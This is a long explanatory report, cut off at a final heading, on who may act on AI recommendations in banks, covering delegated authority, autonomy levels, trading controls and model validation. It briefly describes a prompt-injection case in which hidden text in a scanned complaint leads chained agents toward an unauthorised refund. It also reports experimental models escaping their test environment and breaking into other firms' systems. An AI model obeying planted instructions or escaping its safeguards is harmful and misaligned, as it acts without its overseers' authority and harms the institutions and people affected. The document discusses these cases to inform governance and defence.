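# Who may act on an AI recommendation in a financial institution

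## What happens between an AI recommendation and an action?

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend actions such as refusing a loan, closing a money-laundering alert or selling part of a portfolio. A recommendation has no effect until a person at the institution or another piece of software adopts it. The institution therefore has to decide who or what may adopt recommendations, up to what amount, and who answers for the result. Institutions settled the same questions for human staff long before AI, through signing limits and chains of delegated powers. What is new is how much of the chain software can take over. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a study for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, forecasts AI that will recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed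 limits.

### From a score to a letter of refusal

Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for a £40,000 loan. The bank's model uses her accounts and credit history to estimate a 9% chance that she will default within two years. The bank does not lend to small businesses when this figure is above 8%, so the software marks the application "decline". An underwriter, the employee who judges loan applications, looks at the figures and confirms the recommendation. The loan system then closes the application and sends the owner a refusal letter.

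In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish four steps that may look like a single event on the underwriter's screen: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They argue that using a model to score an applicant differs, in law and in risk, from having software turn the applicant down and write the refusal to the file.

The 9% is the prediction, a factual estimate of how often applicants like the baker fail to repay. The people who built the model can defend it with repayment records. Later repayments will also test it, but only for borrowers who received loans, so the bank will never find out whether the baker would have repaid.

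The 9% prediction leads to a recommendation to decline only once somebody has chosen the 8% cut-off by weighing the losses on bad loans against the income from good ones. Repayment records alone cannot settle that choice. A credit committee or the head of the lending business usually makes it, and they are the people to ask whether the recommendation makes sense. A bank with the same model and a 10% cut-off would lend. A small change in a score can also reverse the recommendation. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on data from the credit-scoring company FICO in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold and reverse the recommendation.

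The underwriter's confirmation is the decision to refuse the applicant. Only a person with the power to refuse applicants on the bank's behalf can make it. A data scientist who is certain that the 9% figure is right does not have that power, and neither does a gifted trainee.

Execution is the step in which the bank closes the file and sends the letter. The people who run the loan system have to be able to show that the bank did what the underwriter decided, to the right applicant, and nothing else. This step includes the commitment, the moment when the action binds the institution. When the bank grants a loan, that moment is the signature or the release of the money. A mistake caught before then only needs correcting, but one caught later may cost the bank £40,000.

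Software can merge these steps without anyone having planned it. Darapaneni and colleagues give an invented example of a government revenue office that uses three AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software as tools). The first reads citizens' complaints, the second looks up the file and drafts a reply, and the third updates records and pays small refunds. A complaint arrives with a scanned page that contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The first agent summarises the page accurately, including the instruction. The second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, which the third is able to pay. Every component has worked as its builders intended, but the office is about to pay a refund that no human decided to pay.

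### The power to decide

The underwriter holds what economists call a decision right, and the data scientist does not. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". To them, having power means that one's decision "will be operative", or take effect. Inside a company, the right normally comes without ownership. A machine operator may run the machine but may not sell it and keep the proceeds, and an underwriter may commit the bank's money but has no claim on it.

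In a bank, the board of directors holds these rights first and passes them down. For example, the board gives a credit committee power over business lending, and the committee lets an underwriter decide on loans up to £50,000 until the end of the year. A decision right passed down with limits on amount, type and duration is called delegated authority, and the document that sets out the limits is called a mandate.

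Model evaluation is any measurement of how well a model performs. Model validation is narrower. It is an independent check of the model's design, data and results. Banks carry it out before and during use, and banking supervisors expect them to. Neither authorizes anyone to act on a model's recommendation. For that, the institution has to grant a deployment permission, which is its approval to use an AI system for a stated purpose, with stated actions, limits and responsible people. For example, the validators may be satisfied that the 9% figure is sound before anyone has agreed that software may send the letters.

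Technical access is not a substitute for authority either. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) identifies separate bases for the customer's instruction, the institution's authority and the software's access to the institution's systems. The baker can request a loan through her application form, but the form cannot authorise one. A program whose login lets it change the status of a loan application is technically able to refuse her, but it has the authority to do so only if the bank granted it.

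### Four levels of delegation

Engineers have used graded scales for decades to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For finance, Han uses four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The table adapts Han's examples.

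| Level | Credit | Money-laundering control | Trading | Wealth management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve the applicant's credit data | Retrieve evidence about an alert | Retrieve market data | Bring up information for the adviser |
| Recommend | Recommend loan terms | Recommend closing or escalating the alert | Propose trades | Recommend a mix of investments |
| Act with approval | Issue the terms a person approved | Close or escalate the alert once a person agrees | Submit the orders a person approved | Carry out the rebalancing a person approved |
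| Act autonomously | Approve, refuse or price the loan | Monitor accounts and act on alerts | Execute trades and adapt them | Rebalance the portfolio |

The institution hands over the four steps of the baker's case at different points in the table. Between "recommend" and "act with approval" it gives up only the execution. A person still decides, but software now sends the letter or places the order. This removes a check, because someone who has to key in an order gets a second chance to notice that it is absurd. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) marks the same boundary in its framework for the oil company ExxonMobil. Once a system crosses that boundary, an error is an unwanted action rather than bad advice.

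The AI makes the decision itself only at the last level, where a person sets the limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards, but no one rules on individual cases. Regulators do not assume that finance can avoid this. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech that having a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

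The bank could use the baker's model at any of the four levels without changing any of its parameters. It could show the underwriter only the 9%, add the word "decline", send the letter when she clicks, or send it without a click.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (The Mills Review also has a five-role "autonomy spectrum", which starts with the same three names according to a law firm's summary, TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.) They describe how one agent, with the same tools and the same research request, would work at different levels. At the lowest, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms.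 Two levels up, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and asks the user about their preferences. These are sketches, not experiments, so they show that a developer can build the same agent either way, but not which way works better.

Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy. The organisation then picks a level at or below that ceiling after considering risk, reversibility and who would answer for a failure. This seems right for agents that plan their own work, but it fits credit scoring badly. A scoring model cannot plan, and their scale puts a simple pattern-recognition model at the lowest level, where a person invokes it for each task. Yet a bank that connects such a model to a cut-off rule has a system that refuses loans all day without human supervision. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the whole system, including the cut-off rule.

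### What "advisory" describes

Advisory AI produces recommendations that a person or another system must adopt before anything happens. A software company can truthfully describe a scoring model as advisory because it only returns a score and a suggestion. But if a bank feeds that suggestion to a rules engine that refuses every applicant marked "decline", the bank is using advisory AI to refuse applicants automatically. "Advisory" describes the workflow around the model, so nobody can verify the label by examining the model alone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats the need for human approval as a matter of how the interaction is designed, and reversibility as a property of the action itself.

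A practical way to tell whether software is advising or acting is to check what happens when nobody responds. For example, software might recommend closing most of the money-laundering alerts in a queue. If each alert stays open until an analyst closes it, the recommendation is advice. If an alert closes automatically after 48 hours unless an analyst objects, the software is closing alerts and the analyst has a veto, even though the screen could look the same in both cases.

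The workflow also determines what counts as an acceptable recommendation. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, has an advisory setting in which the model may explain, prioritise and suggest checks but may not issue an instruction that the plant could execute directly. Technically useful advice still fails if it goes beyond that role. The permitted role can shrink during an incident, for instance when the evidence gets worse. Output describing a broader action as necessary never expands the role, and a bank could adopt this rule unchanged.

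A reviewer sees a recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. Departing from it is an override. Suppose the underwriter has confirmed the last 3,000 recommendations without an override. Formally, the decision right is hers, but by Jensen and Meckling's test of power, the model's output is what reliably takes effect, and her confirmation adds a delay. A recommendation that people always adopt works as a decision, whatever the procedures call it. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2023 about credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA produced and lenders drew on heavily.

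An underwriter who accepts every recommendation may have stopped thinking, but the model may also be good, or the bank may send her only the easy files. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how long she spends on each case, whether she has any information the model did not, and how difficult it is for her to reject a recommendation. If she must write a justification to reject one but can accept it with a click, the bank has made her more likely to accept, whatever the file contains.

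### The people around the recommendation

Besides the reviewer, a recommendation involves people the baker will never meet. The bank's business owner runs the activity that uses the AI, here small-business lending. This person wants the tool, asks for the deployment permission and takes the losses into the department's results. An independent risk function, whose staff are not paid for making loans, sets limits and validates models. Internal audit checks afterwards whether everyone did what they were supposed to. The board grants the authority in the first place and decides how much risk the bank will take. Many regulators also want an accountable person, a named individual who must answer for an area of activity. When a case is too large or too odd for the reviewer, she escalates it, meaning she passes it to someone with greater authority.

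Banks usually sort these people into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, including the business owner and normally the reviewer. The second is the risk and compliance staff who set limits for the first line and challenge it. The third is internal audit, which examines both and reports to the board.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a company's decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that when the people running a company do not bear most of the financial consequences, the company survives by separating those who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it. In this scheme, an AI recommendation is an initiation, and a reviewer who confirms every recommendation is not really ratifying any of them. Fama and Jensen were worried about managers serving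 their own interests. A credit model has no interests of its own, but the business owner who chose it, and perhaps argued for the cut-off, does. Separating proposal from approval still guards against that person's self-interest, provided that the reviewer does not work to the same lending target.

The outside vendor belongs to none of the three lines. It holds no decision right in the bank, but it can change the baker's score because, as Han points out, the suppliers of the large models underneath AI agents update them on their own schedules. This is the normal situation in Britain. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey of regulated firms, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). High-materiality systems are the ones that matter most to the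 firm. Only 24% of the firms claimed to understand their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and because they were describing themselves, the 24% is, if anything, too high. In the other firms, a business owner who asks to use a bought-in model is seeking authority over something that the firm, by its own account, does not understand in depth.

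## How do financial institutions assign authority to act, and how much has gone to AI?

A business owner who asks for a deployment permission is asking for some of the authority that the board delegates. The board keeps a few decisions for itself, such as how much total risk the bank will take and whether to make its largest loans. It delegates the rest through committees to named employees. The limits can only get tighter along the way, because nobody can delegate more authority than they received.

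In *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2000), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, asks each bank to make clear who has the final say in approving a loan or changing its terms. The committee says banks usually combine individual signatures, joint signatures and committee decisions, depending on the size and nature of the loan. It also says a person's authority should match their expertise.

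Standard Chartered described such a chain in its annual reports of the early 2010s. A credit committee approved the major loans. Individuals approved the rest, within limits that depended on their judgement, their experience and how much the bank could lose on the customer. Two people with the same job title could therefore have different limits.

Software has no career on which a bank could base a limit, but the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) still ask banks to set out the powers and limits of any automated model they use for credit decisions, as well as those of each decision-maker. Practice may lag behind this guidance. Leigh Coney, the founder of WorkWise Solutions, argues in Private Banker International that most private banks brought AI into client work before settling who decides. Coney gives no figures to support this, but a bank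 can easily check whether it is true of its own tools.

### A loan with three tiers of approval

Loan size is a poor measure of what a bank might lose, so banks commonly reduce the amount a person may approve as the borrower's risk grade worsens. A model usually produces this grade, which is the bank's classification of how likely the borrower is to default.

Suppose the baker's bank has the limits below. The figures are invented. The percentages are the model's estimates of default risk, and the cut-off between "approve" and "decline" is still 8%.

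| Who decides | May approve, risk under 4% | May approve, risk 4–8% | May approve against a "decline" | May refuse against an "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | Up to £50,000 | Up to £25,000 | Never | Within own limit, with a written reason |
| Senior credit officer | Up to £500,000 | Up to £250,000 | Up to £50,000 | Within own limit, with a written reason |
| Credit committee | Up to £5 million | Up to £2.5 million | Up to £500,000 | Within own limit, with a written reason |

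A removals company asks for £180,000 to buy vans. The model estimates the risk at 6%, and the AI recommends approval. The underwriter can approve only up to £25,000 at that level of risk, so she prepares the file, adds her opinion and escalates it to the senior credit officer, who can decide alone on requests up to £250,000. He refuses because he knows that the company's biggest customer is about to close, which isn't in the model's data. Nobody above him has to sign the refusal, even though it goes against the AI's recommendation.

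The AI marked the baker's application for £40,000 "decline", and the underwriter can confirm that refusal herself. But if the baker has just signed a contract to supply a supermarket and the underwriter now thinks the loan is sound, she still cannot approve it. She has to persuade the senior credit officer, who may approve up to £50,000 against the AI's advice. If the baker had asked for £60,000, the case would have gone to the committee.

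The bank makes it harder to approve an applicant against advice than to refuse one against advice, because only an approval puts its money at risk. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Credit Card Activities Manual* (2007) calls approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off a low-side override, and refusing one who passed a high-side override.

A good argument against making refusal so easy is that repayments eventually show whether an approval against advice was wise, but can never show whether a refusal was. An underwriter who is too cautious, or prejudiced against certain applicants, could refuse good customers for years without producing a single bad loan. The written reasons in the last column help only if someone from the risk function regularly reads a sample of them.

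The table also lets the model's risk estimate determine which human may decide, perhaps without anyone having intended it. A florist's request for £40,000 with an estimated risk of 3.9% is within the underwriter's authority. If a routine model update moves the estimate to 4.1%, the same request has to go to the senior credit officer. The AI still only recommends, but anyone who can influence its estimate, including a vendor, can also influence who decides.

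An older weakness of limits by amount is that a lender can split a £90,000 loan into two of £45,000 to stay under the limit. Banks therefore normally add up everything a customer and its connected companies owe before applying the limit. Software that handles each application separately needs the same total, or it can approve several loans to one customer that are each within its limit but together exceed it.

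To let the AI approve loans without a person, this bank could add a fourth row with, say, a limit of £10,000 for risks under 2%, and "never" in both override columns.

### Separating the person who prepares from the person who approves

In all these cases the underwriter prepares the larger loans and someone else approves them. Banks apply the same rule to payments, where one employee enters the instruction and another releases it. Standard Chartered kept the two roles apart for loans in all but a few cases, where the person who brought in the loan could approve only limited amounts.

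The collapse of Barings in 1995 shows why the rule exists. At the bank's futures business in Singapore, Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the back office that recorded and settled the trades. This let him hide losses that reached £827 million and destroyed the bank.

A second signature gives much less protection against an honest mistake that both people share. In August 2020 Citibank, which handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million, mostly its own money. Judge Jesse Furman explained the error in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). An employee of the contractor Wipro entered the payment, a colleague checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software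 required three fields.

This matters for AI because a model can easily give the preparer and the approver the same wrong idea. If it misreads the removals company's accounts when drafting the underwriter's file, and then writes the summary that the senior credit officer reads, both people will rely on the same mistake and the second signature will add little protection. The bank can reduce this risk by showing the approver the accounts themselves, or by having a different tool check them. It also has to watch for agents whose login can both enter and release a payment, because that combines the two roles that Barings failed to separate.

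### The officer who decides whether to report

Some authority has no monetary limit and does not increase with rank. British firms covered by the money-laundering rules appoint a nominated officer, usually their money laundering reporting officer. Employees tell this officer about their suspicions under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, and the officer decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. Under the guidance of the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body of British financial trade associations, this decision must be the officer's own, and nobody else in the firm, however senior, may direct or approve it.

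American banks have more freedom to choose who decides. The *BSA/AML Examination Manual* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which US bank examiners use, allows a bank to give the final decision on filing a report to either an individual or a committee. A bank that uses a committee needs a clear way to resolve disagreements. The manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it.

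AI rarely plays a direct part in this decision. It is used earlier, on the alerts that monitoring software produces, most of which analysts close without the officer seeing them. The British guidance lets an employee discuss a suspicion with a line manager, but the manager may not stop it from reaching the officer. An AI that closes alerts does not break this rule, because nobody has formed a suspicion yet, but probably nobody will form one once the alert is closed. A bank that lets software close alerts therefore gives away part of the officer's practical power, even though the officer's formal power is unchanged. The officer should at least approve the limits, such as which types of alert the software may close and how many of them an analyst rechecks.

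### Trading within preset limits

A trader's mandate states which products the trader may deal in, how large a position may grow and how much the trader may lose before having to stop. Staff outside the trading desk monitor these limits. Financial laws on trading, unlike those on lending, have long provided for software that acts without anyone approving each transaction. EU law, for example, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention".

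The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule covers brokers that send orders straight to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must check it and reject it if it would break a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker, not the customer, must generally control these checks. The broker's chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply.

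Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which contains the detailed EU rules, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it and before any substantial update. The firm must set price bands and maximum order sizes, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

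When a firm's own controls block an order, the EU rules let the firm override the block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot approve it alone. This is similar to the rule that kept the baker's underwriter from approving against a "decline".

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

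On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order-routing software. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been installing new code on its eight routing servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without tracking whether they had already been filled.

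In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Without anyone having decided on these positions, Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had chances to prevent it. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that accumulated the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders, so the positions grew to more than a thousand times that amount. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

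Ten years later, on May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* to Citigroup Global Markets Limited (2024), Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright. For the rest, the trader saw a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed it, and $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day.

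The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, by the time the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup's monitoring staff had been slow to pass on the alerts they received. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's banks, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

Both accidents are relevant to how banks give AI authority, though neither involved the kind of AI that banks are now adopting. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but its warnings left the decision to the person who had just made the mistake. Knight had a sensible limit, but only on paper. Setting a limit of £10,000 per loan for an AI agent is easier than enforcing it, and the bank still has to make sure its systems block any loan above that amount.

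### How much authority AI holds

In July 2026, the FCA's *Mills Review* described firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The best measurements of this shift also come from Britain, in a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey answered by 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The survey defined AI broadly, as machines simulating human intelligence, which includes older credit and fraud models as well as chatbots. Firms said that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

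Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, takes the 2% as a sign that institutions are automating parts of the work faster than they are handing over final responsibility. That may be right, but the figure is weak evidence because each use case counts once, whether it summarises meetings for ten people or checks every card payment in the country. Firms also rated 62% of their use cases as low importance. If only one of a bank's fifty systems were fully autonomous, that system could still make most of the bank's individual decisions.

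The 2026 survey asked about AI agents. It drew answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report several kinds of agent:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
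| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% reported in 2024 was a share of use cases, while the 2% reported in 2026 is a share of firms, about two of the 105. Comparing the two figures therefore cannot show whether autonomy has grown.

The 46% is more informative, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may not need approval for each action. If it doesn't, it has delegated authority in the same sense as the underwriter with her £50,000, and nearly half of these firms have granted some. The tasks are mostly minor. The most common agents help with office work and coding, and 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. Even when DIGIT included plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The question was about agents, so these figures may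 not include the older software that has been refusing loans and placing orders for years.

Other surveys give very different answers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That 93% and Britain's 2% probably measure different things, since the British figure covers only broad autonomy, while the other may include agents that can do little more than reschedule a meeting without asking. The British survey is the better guide because it separates the levels of autonomy and includes questions about particular actions. But the firms that filled in a long questionnaire from their regulators may be better organised than the rest.

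Even these firms have granted authority faster than they have set up oversight of it. While 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Responsibility is also not always clear. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms held their executives accountable for AI use cases, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named business users. Most firms listed at least three accountable people or bodies.

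### What named firms let AI do

Banks' announcements are a poor guide to how much authority AI has because they mostly give user numbers. JPMorganChase had 200,000 people on LLM Suite, its internal AI platform, within eight months of releasing it in 2024. Bank of America says over 90% of its employees use its internal assistant. Sisodia, who collected these figures, treats them as evidence of what the banks deployed and how they describe it, not as independent evidence of what it achieved. They are even weaker evidence of delegation, since 200,000 people can use a drafting tool that has no authority to act. Descriptions of the workflow are more useful. For example, Morgan Stanley's Debrief turns a client meeting into notes and a follow-up email that the adviser can edit, which puts it at the "recommend" level.

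Job titles for software can mislead in the same way. BNY, an American bank that holds and services assets for other institutions, has "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers, as the Wall Street Journal reported in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (2025). Some fix weaknesses in code and others validate payment instructions. Each works within one team to limit its access, which is a narrower mandate than most human employees have. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the term has no clear definition.

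JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a November 2026 Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that, according to executives, some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that carry out independent research. But the firm encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, not to come up with the investment case.

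The line may be less firm than it sounds. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Bridgewater had started a fund of about $2 billion that uses machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. Both reports can be true if people at Bridgewater still approve what the fund's models propose, or if "AI" in the later report means agents built on language models. In the first case, it matters how often those people reject a proposal. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders consider agentic trading distant because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they also have jobs to protect.

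A better reason for caution comes from a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School. Trading programs that repeatedly reacted to one another ended up manipulating prices without communicating, 凤凰网 reports. The limits in trading law do not address this problem, since each program could stay within its own limits on price and size while it happened.

Some American banks have tightened controls on their AI agents since the summer of 2026, after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several banks responded by setting up teams to examine their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that banks were limiting what internal agents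 can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two described tighter limits on agents' credentials and authorised activities. Large American banks have also restricted or blocked the outside agents that customers bring to their accounts.

This anonymous testimony about unnamed banks shows the direction of change but not its size. It is stronger evidence than an announcement because it concerns what banks have done to their own systems. One source added that banks were limiting how long an agent can keep working and preparing backup plans in case they have to shut one down, which a bank needs only if the agent already does work that cannot simply stop.

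## Why does a good model evaluation not settle permission to act?

Before a bank gives software authority over loans or payments, it normally tests the model that the software relies on. Bad results are a good reason to refuse permission, but several questions remain even when the results are good. The bank could answer some of them with better tests, but it can't answer the others by testing.

### What validation establishes

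On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the main American guidance on checking models. The old guidance had shaped banks' practice since 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7 and its replacement as SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's numbering. The OCC issued the replacement as Bulletin 2026-13.

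The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The 2011 definition was wider because it did not require complexity and also included methods based on mathematical theories, according to a law firm's comparison of the two texts, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

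At the baker's bank, the software that estimated her 9% default risk is a model under the new definition, but the program that sends the refusal letter is not. The rule to decline anyone whose estimated risk is above 8% is a borderline case, because it is fixed but the bank may have used economic reasoning to choose the threshold. The guidance therefore clearly covers the prediction, but not everything that follows from it.

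Validation still has the three parts it had in 2011, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Validators check whether the method and its assumptions make sense (conceptual soundness), compare the estimates with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking as conditions change (ongoing monitoring). For the baker's model, they would ask whether business accounts are a sensible basis for predicting default, whether about 9 in 100 borrowers with a 9% estimate defaulted, and whether that was still true last quarter.

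If the model passes, the bank has good reason to take the 9% literally, at least for applicants like those in its records. This matters because a limit such as "no loans above 8%" offers no protection if a displayed 8% could just as well mean 20%.

The agencies also want a bank to check a model more thoroughly if the model is more material, which depends on its purpose and its exposure. Exposure means how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. But a £100 million portfolio is the same size whether an underwriter reads every file or software refuses applicants on its own, so its size doesn't indicate who has authority to act. Materiality also determines only how thoroughly the bank should check the model, not who may act on the result.

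Banks are free to depart from all of this guidance. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from badly managed models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the yearly review that SR 11-7 called for, and now give more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' position in the organisation.

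The biggest omission from SR 26-2 is generative and agentic AI, the systems that banks are now most eager to give authority to. The agencies left them out because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks have to manage it under their general risk controls. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) concerns a separate consultation about outside suppliers.

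The OCC has filled part of the gap on its own. On November 4 it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the US government's new term for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework starts with the actions a system may take, under the heading of purpose, and covers model risk management later as one of several controls. The OCC (2026) also suggests that banks may classify risk by the consequences of a failure instead of the sophistication of the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The framework shows banks what examiners may ask, but it creates no requirements for them, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses.

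### One estimate, two actions

Suppose another lender's thoroughly validated model estimates a customer's risk of default at 10%. The customer already has a credit line, which lets her borrow up to a limit whenever she likes, and has applied for a new loan. The lender has to decide whether to make the loan and whether to cut the line. The table shows what each action brings in or costs per £100, using invented amounts.

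| Action | If she repays | If she defaults | Average at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the loan | +4 | −60 | −2.4 |
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the credit line | 0 | −40 | −4 |
| Cut the credit line | −10 | 0 | −9 |

If the risk of default is *p*, the new loan earns 4(1 − *p*) − 60*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 4/64, or 6.25%. Cutting the line costs 10(1 − *p*) on average and keeping it costs 40*p*, so cutting is cheaper only when *p* is above 10/50, or 20%. At a 10% risk of default, the lender should refuse the loan and keep the line.

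The customer, the model and the estimate are the same in both decisions. Someone who knows only that the 10% estimate is accurate cannot tell which action to take, because that also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Some of those costs come from the lender's accounts, but others are judgements. The £10 for wrongly cutting a line includes a guess about how many good customers will take offence and leave, and perhaps some concern for the customers themselves. If the lender put this cost below about £4.40, it would cut the line at the same 10% risk. Validators can check the arithmetic, but they can't use the model's record of predicting defaults to choose between £4 and £10.

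A fault in the model can also harm one use without affecting the other. Evaluators often judge credit models by how well they rank customers from safe to risky. A model could rank everyone correctly, and so get the highest possible ranking score, while reporting only half of each customer's true risk. The customer with a true risk of 10% would then show 5%, and the lender would make her a loan that loses £2.40 per £100 on average. Her credit line would correctly stay open, but the lender would make mistakes on the lines of customers with true risks between 20% and 40%. The ranking score would not reveal this fault, but outcomes analysis would, because twice as many customers would default as the model predicted.

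Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve. The 10% comes from records of customers whose lines mostly stayed open. Cutting a line may itself cause a default, for instance when a shop relies on it to pay suppliers in a slow month. To find out, the lender needs evidence about customers whose lines it did cut, ideally from a trial that selected some of them at random.

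A deployment permission therefore has to name the action as well as the model. If it only allows staff to "use the default model in retail credit", someone will eventually apply the 6.25% cut-off to a decision that requires one of 20%.

### Sound advice that fails as an order

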